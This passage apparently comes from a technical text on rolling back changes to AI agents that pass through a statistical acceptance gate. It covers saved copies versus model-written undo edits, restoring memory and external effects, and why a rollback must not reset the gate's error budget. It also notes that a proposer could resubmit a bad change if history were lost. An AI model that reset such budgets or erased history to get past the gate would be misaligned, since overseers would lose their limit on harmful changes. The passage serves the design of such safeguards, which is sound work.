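A team can reliably restore an earlier version only if it kept a copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* compared restoring an agent's saved instructions with asking a model to write an edit that would undo the change. With the saved copy, 95% of tasks had the same outcome as before the change, exactly as many as when the researchers ran the original agent twice. Three undo edits written by the model matched the original on only 75% to 90% of tasks, while a repeat run of the original matched on 98% of those tasks. The three edits were similar to one another, so this is a narrow test.

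The copy has to include more than the instructions or weights. Lonkar's list includes tool versions, settings that turn features on or off, rules for directing requests, and whatever is needed to make stored memories work with the old version. If the bad version wrote false information into memory, the team also has to restore or correct that memory. Actions outside the system need their own remedies, such as refunding a mistaken payment. Luo and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's software does not repair a damaged object.

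In *Exo* (2026), an agent's code, stored state and working environment can be rolled back separately. The history of events stays intact, so the agent keeps the evidence of what it tried. Without that history, a proposer could submit the same bad change again.

For each attempt, the record should identify the exact candidate and incumbent, the test data, the result, the level spent and the decision. For each release, it should also give the dates, the number of users or tasks affected, any alarms and the reason for a rollback. The gate has to keep this record where a rollback will not change it, because otherwise restoring last month's version of the system would also restore last month's budget.

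### Why undoing a change does not restore the budget

The error budget limits the chance that the gate accepts a harmful change, even one that is later removed. A rollback therefore does not restore any of the budget already used, whether on accepted or rejected candidates. For this reason, Lonkar numbers all tests in one sequence that a rollback cannot reset. Wu and colleagues' image classifier had used 3.3 percentage points of its 5% budget after two attempts. If they had later found a fault in the accepted version and restored the original, they would still have had only 1.7 points left.

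Closed alpha-spending, described earlier, does return a test's level after an acceptance, but it does so whether or not anyone later undoes the change.

Giving the gate a new budget after every rollback would raise the overall limit each time, as would resetting it after a crash. The number of harmful acceptances could keep growing while the current budget never appeared to be exceeded. A team can start a new run with a second 5% budget, but it should then report a combined limit of 10% for the two runs.

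A rollback also changes the system without passing through the gate. A rollback after a false alarm may remove a real improvement, so Wu and colleagues' guarantee that the score never falls no longer covers the whole run. The next candidate has to beat the restored version, and earlier comparisons with the removed version are not evidence that it does.
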